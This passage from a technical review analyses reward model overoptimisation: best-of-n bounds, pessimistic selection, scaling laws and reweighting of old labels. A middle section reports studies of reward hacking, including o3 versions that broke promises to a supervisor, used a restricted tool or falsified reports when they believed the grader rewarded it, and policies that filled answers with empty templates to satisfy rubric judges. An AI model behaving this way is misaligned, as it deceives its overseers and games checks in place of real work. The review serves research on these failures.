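Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. More draws raise the chance of finding a good response, but also the chance of finding one the reward model badly overrates. In the worst case, the best n grows in proportion to ε^(−2/3), where ε is the reward model's typical error, so reducing that error to an eighth allows about four times as many draws.

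### Why the error grows at most like √n

Best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n draws. A response with probability π_ref(y|x) appears among them with probability at most n·π_ref(y|x), so best-of-n can make no response more than n times as likely. The coverage coefficient C is the average density ratio over the new policy's responses, so it is also at most n. The change-of-measure bound then limits the average error to √(n·ε²).

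In the two-response example from the second section, the reference policy produces the overrated response B one time in a thousand, and ε² is 0.001. Best-of-n returns B whenever at least one draw is B, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. The error is 1 on B and 0 on the other response, so the average error under best-of-n equals this probability.

| n | Chance of returning B | √(n·ε²) | √(C·ε²) |
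|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.32 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The last column uses the policy's actual coverage coefficient, which is well below n, as is typical. If scores never tie and no single response is common, best-of-n makes a response that outscores a share u of the reference policy's responses n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging this ratio over the responses best-of-n selects gives C = n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-1,000 has a coverage coefficient of 500 but a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats.

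### The best number of draws

Judged by error alone, the safest choice would be n = 1. Regret also counts the good responses that a small sample misses. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with any policy whose coverage coefficient is C, when rewards lie between 0 and R. If n is at least about C·ln(R/ε), then up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term falls as n grows. Its derivation compares best-of-n with a procedure that uses the same n draws to imitate the comparison policy. The procedure accepts each draw with a probability proportional to its density ratio under that policy, with the ratio capped at M. The cap excludes at most C/M of the comparison policy's probability, and about M·ln(R/ε) draws almost always produce an accepted response. Best-of-n picks a draw that scores at least as high as the accepted one, so its score falls short of the comparison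 policy's by at most about R·C/M. The second term is how much the reward model may overrate the response that best-of-n picks.

If C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, and we ignore the logarithm and constants, the two terms are 1 and 0.03 with 10 draws, both 0.1 with 100 draws, and 0.01 and 0.32 with 1,000 draws. Their sum is smallest at about 160 draws, where it is 0.19. In general, the best n is proportional to (R·C/ε)^(2/3), and the regret bound is then proportional to (R·C·ε²)^(1/3). The lower bound for all algorithms is proportional to √(C·ε²), or 0.03 here. The relative gap between the two bounds widens as reward models improve, because dividing ε by eight divides the lower bound by eight but best-of-n's bound by only four.

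A simple case shows why the rising term is unavoidable. Suppose n = 100 and ε = 0.05, and the reference policy usually gives worthless responses. One response in 20 is worth 1, but the reward model scores it 0.84. One in 200 is worth 0.5, but the reward model scores it 1. The mean squared error is then about ε², the most allowed. At least one of the 100 draws is the overrated response 39% of the time, and best-of-n then returns it, so the regret is about 0.2. The same construction works for any n if the overrated response is just common enough to turn up among the n draws.

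A more unusual example illustrates the falling term. Suppose the reference policy gives a list of responses with probabilities 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, and the comparison policy gives the same responses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The density ratio doubles with each response, but each response adds only 1/3 to C. If the doubling stops after 30 responses, C is about 11 while the largest ratio is about a billion. Any method that chooses among n draws must underproduce the rarest responses, which make up roughly 1/n of what the comparison policy gives. If the reward is concentrated on those responses, the method loses roughly 1/n in reward.

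Huang and colleagues prove that for every n there is a problem with a small C on which best-of-n's regret is at least ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The problem can differ for each n, so a developer who can measure true reward on a particular task may find an n that works well there. But knowing ε and C isn't enough to choose an n that always works well.

Best-of-n does better when the comparison policy's largest density ratio M is modest, because the falling term becomes R·e^(−n/M), which shrinks much faster than 1/n. The best guarantee is then √(M·ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. For example, a policy that draws from the best tenth of responses has M = 10. With ε = 0.01, the falling term is down to 0.01 after only 46 draws, and the other term is 0.07.

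Tasks with right and wrong answers fit this case. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are correct, a policy that gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions, makes each of them 10 times as likely. M and C are then both 10, so well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal.

### Separating caution from the number of draws

In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and how far the policy may move. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the χ²-penalised policy of the previous section without any training. The number of draws n still sets the amount of computation, but β controls how far the policy may move.

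The algorithm first estimates that policy's normalising constant λ. It draws n responses, scores them, and finds the λ at which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average 1. Suppose four draws score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. Then λ is 0.5, because the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3.

The algorithm then runs rejection sampling on a fresh set of draws, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. If scores can't exceed 1, the largest weight is (1 − 0.5)/0.1 = 5, so a response that scores 0.8 has a 60% chance of acceptance and one that scores 0.6 has a 20% chance. The algorithm returns the first response it accepts, or one more random draw if it accepts none, whereas best-of-four would always have returned the response that scored 0.8. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues instead reused the first set of draws and fell back on best-of-n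 when no draw passed.

Extra draws make the estimate of λ more accurate and acceptance more certain, but they don't make the selection greedier. In the two-response example with β = 0.05, the chance of returning B approaches 1.1% as n grows, whereas under best-of-n it approaches 100%.

The number of draws needed grows with the largest weight, which is about R/β here. A KL penalty allows far larger weights, which would make the same procedure impractical.

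Once n exceeds about R/β times a logarithmic factor, the algorithm matches the regret guarantee of the exact χ²-penalised policy up to a constant factor, and it keeps that guarantee for every larger n. With the best β, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, its regret is of order 0.03 with n of order 300, compared with 0.1 and 100 for best-of-n. Some extra sampling is unavoidable, since Huang and colleagues prove that any selection method needs roughly 1/ε draws to reduce its regret to order ε.

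Developers still have to tune β, and the guarantee is only a lower bound on true reward. If the algorithm starts above that bound, its true reward can still fall towards it as n grows.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The table compares the Mistral 7B result for the weakest reward model, OASST, with results for other policies on the same school maths problems (GSM8K). It shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, with up to 8,192 draws per question. OASST has 1.4 billion parameters and Llama-RM has 3 billion.

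| Reference policy | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimism | Llama-RM, best-of-n | Llama-RM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.7 | +5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +27.4 | +27.5 |

With OASST, best-of-n accuracy rose at first and then fell as n grew. By 8,192 draws, best-of-n did worse than a single random answer for every policy. Pessimism prevented this decline, although its gains for the two Phi models are within one standard error of zero. With Llama-RM, even 8,192 draws did not visibly reduce accuracy, and best-of-n and pessimism were practically tied.

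The comparison is biased towards pessimism because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that best-of-n performs similarly to pessimism when n is well tuned. This fits their theory, since answers to these questions are either right or wrong. They expect a larger gap on tasks scored on a finer scale, such as judging whole proofs, but their small test on open-ended instructions was too noisy to separate the methods.

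In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) ran a similar comparison with up to 1,024 draws and added a test in which a separate reward model supplied the true reward. Best-of-n again tended to raise true reward and then lower it, while the pessimistic rule levelled off early and missed some gains. They argue that greedy selection suits prompts where few responses score near the maximum, and caution suits prompts where many do. Their method estimates how common these high scores are from the highest scores in each sample and adjusts its caution accordingly. It reached higher true reward than the pessimistic rule without best-of-n's later decline.

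However, the paper's formula for the pessimistic rule makes a response's weight proportional to its score and omits the subtraction of λ. If the experiments used that formula, no setting of β could have concentrated the choice on the best responses. That would help explain why the rule levelled off so early.

### Counting wins instead of reward

Sriraman and Block (2026) give a more favourable account of best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response has a higher true reward than one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They also replace ε² with the pairwise error ε_pw, the share of random pairs of reference responses that r̂ and r* order differently. A pair counts half if only one of r̂ and r* scores it as a tie. They chose these measures because developers train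 reward models on comparisons, and benchmarks for open-ended tasks usually report win rates.

A misordered pair loses at most one win, and best-of-n makes each response at most n times more likely, so errors add at most n·ε_pw to the regret. The rest of the regret again comes from the part of the comparison policy that n draws can't reproduce, and is at most about C/n. Ignoring logarithms, the best n is √(C/ε_pw) and the regret is of order √(C·ε_pw). With C = 10 and ε_pw = 0.001, the best n is 100 and the regret bound is 0.2. Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no other way of choosing among draws has a better worst-case guarantee in terms of ε_pw.

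This is still a worst-case result, and it implies little about ordinary reward models. If a reward model misorders 10% of pairs, n·ε_pw reaches 1 at 10 draws, and the bound guarantees nothing from then on. If the opponent is another policy, such as a benchmark's strong comparison model, the error term is also multiplied by the largest density ratio between that opponent and the reference policy.

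Drawing too many samples can still lead to reward hacking. In the two-response example, best-of-1,000 beats the reference policy only 18% of the time, compared with 50% for a single random draw.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to choose at random from the top 1/M of the draws. With M = 10 and 1,000 draws, the developer returns one of the top 100 at random. For large n, no response becomes more than about 10 times as likely as it is in a single draw, and the chance of returning B stays near 1%. Apart from a 1/n term, the regret bound depends on M instead of n, so more draws don't worsen it.

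This protects against careless choices of n more than it improves selection. By the reward model's own scores, a random pick from the top tenth beats a reference response 95% of the time and has a coverage coefficient of 10. Best-of-20 has nearly identical figures. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain dominant where this protection isn't needed.

Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ² method's regret in win rate can exceed their variant's by any factor, even with the best β. They add no experiments of their own, but note that tuned best-of-n mostly beat the χ² method in the earlier experiments, either by performing better or by needing fewer draws. Huang and colleagues describe the same results as showing similar performance.

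### Why the two results are compatible

Average reward depends on how much better one response is than another, while win rate depends only on which is better. Suppose a comparison policy gives an ordinary answer worth 1 in 99% of cases and an exceptional answer worth 51 in the rest, so its average reward is 1.5. A method that never finds the exceptional answer has an average reward a third lower, but its win rate against a reference policy that nearly always gives the ordinary answer is only half a percentage point lower. Sriraman and Block give this as the main reason the two results differ.

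The two papers also start from different assumptions about the reward model, and neither implies the other. Multiplying every true reward by 10 produces a reward model with no pairwise error but a large squared error. Conversely, suppose half of all responses have a true reward of 1, the rest have true rewards between 0 and 0.005, and the reward model adds or subtracts 0.01 at random. The squared error is only 0.0001, but the model misorders about 6% of pairs, all of them among the low-reward responses.

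The hard problem that Huang and colleagues use for large n is an extreme case of small squared error with large pairwise error. Two random draws from its reference policy differ about 40% of the time, and the reward model ranks nearly all of those pairs in the wrong order, mostly by tiny margins. Sriraman and Block's bound gives no guarantee for such a reward model, so best-of-n can fail there without contradicting their theorem.

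When all rewards are either 0 or 1, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. For other rewards, a good win rate doesn't ensure a good average reward. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, the regret in average reward can be arbitrarily large even as the pairwise error approaches zero. A disastrous response that appears one time in a hundred lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point, no matter how much harm it does.

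## What do experiments show about overoptimisation?

True reward usually rises to a peak and then falls as a policy is optimised harder against a reward model, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more labels raise the peak. True reward did not fall in some recent training runs, but those runs differ from the others in too many ways to isolate the cause.

### The original curves

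Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive, because each measurement needs many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the judges with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

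Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that a simple formula with two fitted constants, α and β, described gold reward under each method. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.)

| Method | Gold reward | Peak at d = | Height of peak | Back to zero at d = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/2β | α²/4β | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | exp(α/β − 1) | β·exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

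The peaks come from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd. For reinforcement learning it is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score under best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. Halving β doubles the height of the peak but moves it to 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. A modest improvement in a reward model could therefore move the best-of-n peak to far more draws than a developer would ever take.

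Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, the formula predicted the gold scores well. The evidence for the other formula is weaker, because they chose it after seeing the whole curves and then checked whether a fit to the early part predicted the rest. They did not find a satisfactory formula for the reward model's own score.

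These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling with a small reward model selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about tornadoes that the reward model scored far higher, but its gold score was −0.34. By 30,000 samples, the selected answer was about potholes, and its gold score was higher than that of "A sponge".

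### What moves the peak

Under both methods, β decreased roughly logarithmically as reward model size increased. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, so the fitted curves differed only in β.

More labels helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly improved results, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation, even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

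Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between predicted and actual reward. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence, so it affected gold reward much as stopping training early would. The penalty did raise the reward model's score at that divergence, which widened the gap between that score and gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

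KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning reached and passed its peak gold reward at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n did. Under best-of-n, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that divergence may affect neither the gold reward nor the reward model's score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

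Random noise in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in gold reward. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, as in the fifth section's example, part of every predicted gain would be real, so gold reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. This explanation fits the theory in the earlier sections, but they didn't test it separately.

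The gold model is also easier for reward models to learn from than people would be, because its labels have no noise and it shares an architecture with the reward models trained on them. The setup cannot capture cases where human labels fail to express what people want.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), fit the policy to the preference labels without training a separate reward model. They rearrange the fifth section's formula for the best KL-penalised policy and treat β·ln(π/π_ref) as the reward, where β is again the penalty strength. Training adjusts π to make this implicit reward fit the labels.

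Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation occurs even when no reward model scores new responses. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs did best after seeing only a quarter of the data once, then got worse. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

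Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d did about equally well, so the data don't favour either of the two original shapes.

Held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly, had little or no relation to win rate under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO the relation was weak, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

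Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that appear in none of the labels. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely at first. The data contain two labels comparing A and B, with A preferred in one and B in the other. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever A and B have equal probability. A policy that gives A and B half the time each meets this condition, but so does one that almost always gives C and is equally likely to give A or B the rest of the time. In a small simulated task, all three algorithms moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

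### More labels raise the peak slowly

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used newer and larger models to look for one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their reward models have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

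With M comparisons, the peak gain closely followed

a + b·√(ln M)

For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, a formula using √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training sizes. Formulas using ln M, √M and M explained 99.0%, 80% and 57% respectively. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) over ln M for the two larger reward models, but not for the smallest. When labels were noisy, ln M fitted the smallest model slightly better.

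Returns diminish quickly under both laws. Repeating the improvement gained from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons under the square-root law and 150 million under the plain logarithm. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, although the two curves are almost indistinguishable over the measured range.

The datasets with more labels also had more prompts, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts.

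The square-root law comes from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and only a share p of them suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. The √KL inequality from the fifth section supplies a second limit. Together they give

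gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with ln M, so ten times as many labels would justify about 2.3 more nats.

This formula levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. The theory limits the best achievable gain, and the construction that matches this limit uses a reward model that outputs the exact expected reward given the labels. Maximising such a score can't lower true reward on average, but trained reward models don't have this property. The fitted law describes only the height of the peak, so a developer would still need gold scores to find the n at which it occurs. The experiments didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning, although the same law fitted when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the sampled responses to imitate a KL-penalised policy.

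### Recent training runs that do and don't turn down

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to check each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained policies with such a judge on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, both the training judge (GPT-4o mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored the current policy on separate benchmarks.

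On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit. The training judge's mistakes were almost all false acceptances. At step 600, it accepted an answer that the stronger judge rejected on about 42% of all medical criteria, and rejected one that the stronger judge accepted on only 2.5%.

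As a remedy, Yang and colleagues ignore a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. The science score still fell by 16.4 points when they dropped about half the criteria. They point out that a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. Errors in the stronger judge could produce this pattern if they changed along with the policy, though the empty templates in the answers make this less likely.

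In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a run in which the reward did not diverge from true accuracy. Their judge estimates the probability that the final answer to a maths problem is correct, and they calibrated it beforehand on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Accuracy on a held-out test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly the same as when they trained on the answer key.

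| | Yang and colleagues | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Open-ended medical and science questions | Maths problems with one final answer |
| Policy | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
| Training reward | Share of rubric criteria met | Probability that the answer is correct |
| Measure of truth | A stronger language model | An answer key |
| Where the gap was measured | Separate benchmarks | The policy's answers to training problems |
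| Length of training | At least 600 steps in most runs | 100 steps |

Agnihotri and Kapoor's control experiment makes it doubtful that calibration explains this result. They also trained with a judge built on the same underlying model whose probabilities were about half as accurate. The average reward from this judge stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the true value, again without rising sharply, and the policy still improved to 75.5%.

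A small policy isn't the explanation either. Yang and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter policy averaged 34.4% on science late in training, down from a peak of 50.3%. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size makes little difference.

The length of training is a more plausible reason. The medical run was still improving at step 100, so an experiment that stopped there would not have shown the later fall. Steps aren't strictly comparable between the two runs, though, because their training settings differ. The task probably matters too. A good judge can usually spot a wrong final answer to a maths problem, but a tidy layout can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" regardless of the answer's content. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

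Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge became overconfident when they trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed. Its average estimate of the chance that an answer was correct was 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17. Yet the share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9–10% throughout 50 training steps, and held-out accuracy rose by 1.9 points. The inflated scores did no obvious harm, because the errors didn't grow during training. All these results come from one random seed and one small policy.

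### Models that learn what the grader rewards

In the experiments so far, optimisation finds a reward model's errors by trial and error. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and act on that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

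They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they stated the reverse. They didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish without it.

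A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when they said that it rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. In tests of harmless coding-style choices, the model also became more likely during training to side with the grader against users or developers, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. The size of the trend varied between tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, also reports the effect in a task where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

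A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one can give identical responses as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The training error ε² on those responses is then also identical, and more labels of the same kind won't distinguish the models. This is a problem for any guarantee based on average error.

The coverage coefficient C shows how much can change when the model's beliefs do. Sorting responses into "kept the promise" and "broke it" can only make C smaller, so between the two late copies it is at least

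0.87²/0.09 + 0.13²/0.91 ≈ 8.4

compared with about 1.1 for the earlier version. Suppose a developer labels responses from the copy that associates reward with honesty. The worst-case error for the other copy is then at least 2.9ε on these prompts, although no one has optimised it any further against the reward model. A developer who tracks only how far reinforcement learning has moved the policy would miss this shift.

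A policy that knows how its grader works also makes the worst case more realistic. That case requires the error and the density ratio to line up perfectly, and a policy that can predict where the grader is wrong can directly make those responses more likely. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their scaling laws might break down once models could manipulate the reward model, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

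### Fitted curves and proven bounds

The curves match the theory best at the start of optimisation. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula begins as α√KL, and under the inequality from the fifth section, true reward can't rise faster than σ√(2·KL). If gold scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, α can therefore be at most √2.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning exceeds this limit close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it predicts an impossible gain at any KL divergence below about 0.016 nats. They say the formula probably fails near the origin, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse.

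After the peak, the measured decline is much gentler than the theory allows. Between 1,000 and 60,000 draws, the worst-case error under best-of-n, √(n·ε²), grows by a factor of 7.7, while the downward term in the fitted curve, βd², grows by a factor of only 1.7. Ordinary reward models' errors evidently don't occur in the worst possible places, but the bound has to cover the case where they do.

An imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce a peak. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount never harms best-of-n. But Wahi also describes a production system in which an automatic prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's favoured vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task. Distance from the reference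 policy can limit how large the error gets, but it doesn't determine which of these outcomes will occur.

To use a fitted curve, a developer also has to estimate α and β from measurements of true reward under the optimised policy. Early measurements mostly help estimate α, because β has a clear effect only once the curve has begun to bend. By then, the developer has already produced and scored the responses whose true reward the curve was supposed to predict.

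## Can the old labels be reweighted to fit the new policy?

A developer can give an old label more weight when the new policy is more likely to produce the labelled response. This corrects the reward model if the old data contain enough of those responses. With language models they are usually too rare, so a few labels end up determining the fit. In the main experiment on reward models, the weights were nearly equal, which avoided this problem but makes it doubtful that the weights caused the improvement.

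### Weighting by the density ratio

Let L(x, y) be any measure of how badly the reward model does on a labelled response. The change of measure from the second section gives

E_π[L] = E_ref[w · L]

where w is the density ratio. To estimate the loss under the new policy, a developer can therefore multiply the loss on each old label by w and take the average. Minimising this weighted average fits the reward model to the new policy without any new labels. Statisticians call the method importance weighting. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that for a misspecified model and a large sample, the density ratio is the best weight to use.

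Reweighting improves the straight-line reward model from the first section. The true reward was 4ℓ − ℓ², the reference policy's lengths were spread evenly between 0 and 100 words, and the fitted line was 3ℓ + 1/6. Suppose the new policy's lengths are spread evenly between 50 and 100 words. The weights are 2 for these lengths and 0 for shorter ones, and the weighted fit is 2.5ℓ + 13/24. Its mean squared error on the new policy's responses is 1/2,880, compared with 1/180 for the old line.

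If the new policy instead writes between 110 and 200 words, every old label gets a weight of 0, so there is nothing to fit. A language model's old data could include responses that long, but if the reference policy writes one in every million responses, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 labels include none.

### When equal weights are better

Shimodaira also showed that if the model class contains the truth, equal weights are best in large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. Given enough labels, no method has a worst-case error more than a constant factor below that of ordinary maximum likelihood, which is how developers usually fit reward models. This holds even if the density ratio is infinite. In the 900-word example from the third section, if labels are scores with normally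 distributed noise, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 18.7/n, where 18.7 is the feature coverage C_φ. Every label helps to estimate the same slope, so ignoring some of them makes the estimate noisier.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. But the number of labels their theorem requires grows with the number of parameters, and a reward model may have billions. They also show that weighted fitting is the best method in some worst cases when the model is misspecified and the density ratio is bounded.

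Weights can also have no effect. Ge and colleagues cite a result that, for linear models with more parameters than data points, reweighted training ends at the same model as ordinary training once both fit every label perfectly. When the loss on every label is zero, it stays zero after being multiplied by a weight.

### How many labels are left

The price of reweighting is variance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved guarantees that depend on the mean squared weight, which is the coverage coefficient C. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds M, then for a fixed reward model and N labels, the loss under the new policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

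weighted average loss + 2M·ln(1/δ)/(3N) + √(2C·ln(1/δ)/N)

If C and M are both 1,000 and the developer has 100,000 labels on single responses, the last two terms are 0.02 and 0.24 at 95% confidence. The last term would also be 0.24 with just 100 unweighted labels from the new policy. In general, N weighted labels are about as informative as N/C unweighted labels from the new policy, and N/C is called the effective sample size. Cortes and colleagues also show that if the class contains a model that is wrong everywhere, then under mild conditions there is at least a small fixed probability that some model's weighted loss differs from its true loss by √((C − 1)/4N) or more, so the dependence on C is real.

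In the two-response example from the second section, 10,000 held-out labels on single responses include about ten on the overrated response B. For a policy that always gives B, each of these has a weight of 1,000, so the weighted error averages 1, the correct value. The unweighted average would be 0.001. But the weighted estimate depends on only ten or so labels, so it typically varies by about a third from one sample to the next.

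Reweighting works much less well for comparisons, because both responses need a weight. The weight of a pair is the product of two density ratios, so its mean square is C², or more if C differs between prompts. With C = 1,000, 100,000 old comparisons are worth a tenth of one new comparison, and it would take 100 million old ones to match 100 new ones. C is also at least e^KL, so even 280,000 old comparisons are worth less than one new one once the KL divergence passes about 6.3 nats.

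A developer can estimate the effective sample size from the weights as (Σw)²/Σw², but the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a new policy gives B half the time and the developer has 500 labels on single responses. There is a 61% chance that none of the labels is on B. If none is, every weight is 0.5 and the formula gives 500, although N/C is only 2. The only sign of the error is that the weights average 0.5 instead of the expected 1, and rescaling them to average 1 removes that sign.

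Some recent methods use these quantities to control policy updates. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that limits the mean squared weight and another that scales the learning rate by the effective sample size. These methods correct for responses sampled from a slightly outdated version of the policy, which differs from the current policy much less than a fully optimised policy differs from its reference policy.

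### Making the weights less extreme

Cortes and colleagues tested reweighting on two-dimensional data, with training points drawn from a narrower distribution than the target. Reweighting worked well when the training distribution's standard deviation was 75% of the target's. At 30%, the classifier was still wrong almost half the time after 5,000 training points. C is finite only when this ratio is above about 71%, and below that a few extreme points can dominate the fit.

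The usual remedy is to cap the weights. In the 75% case, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Cortes and colleagues got better results by sorting the weights into groups and replacing each weight with its group's average.

Another option is to raise each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the weights are unchanged, and with η = 0 they are all equal. A third is the relative density ratio, which replaces the reference policy in the denominator with a mixture of the two policies:

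w_α = π / (α·π_ref + (1 − α)·π) = w / (α + (1 − α)·w)

The weight can never exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 10 when α = 0.9. For the policy that gives B half the time, this raises the effective sample size from N/250 to N/1.3, which makes the fit far less noisy. However, labels on B now get only 1.8% of the total weight instead of half, so the model is mostly fitted to the old policy.

### Retraining the reward model in stages

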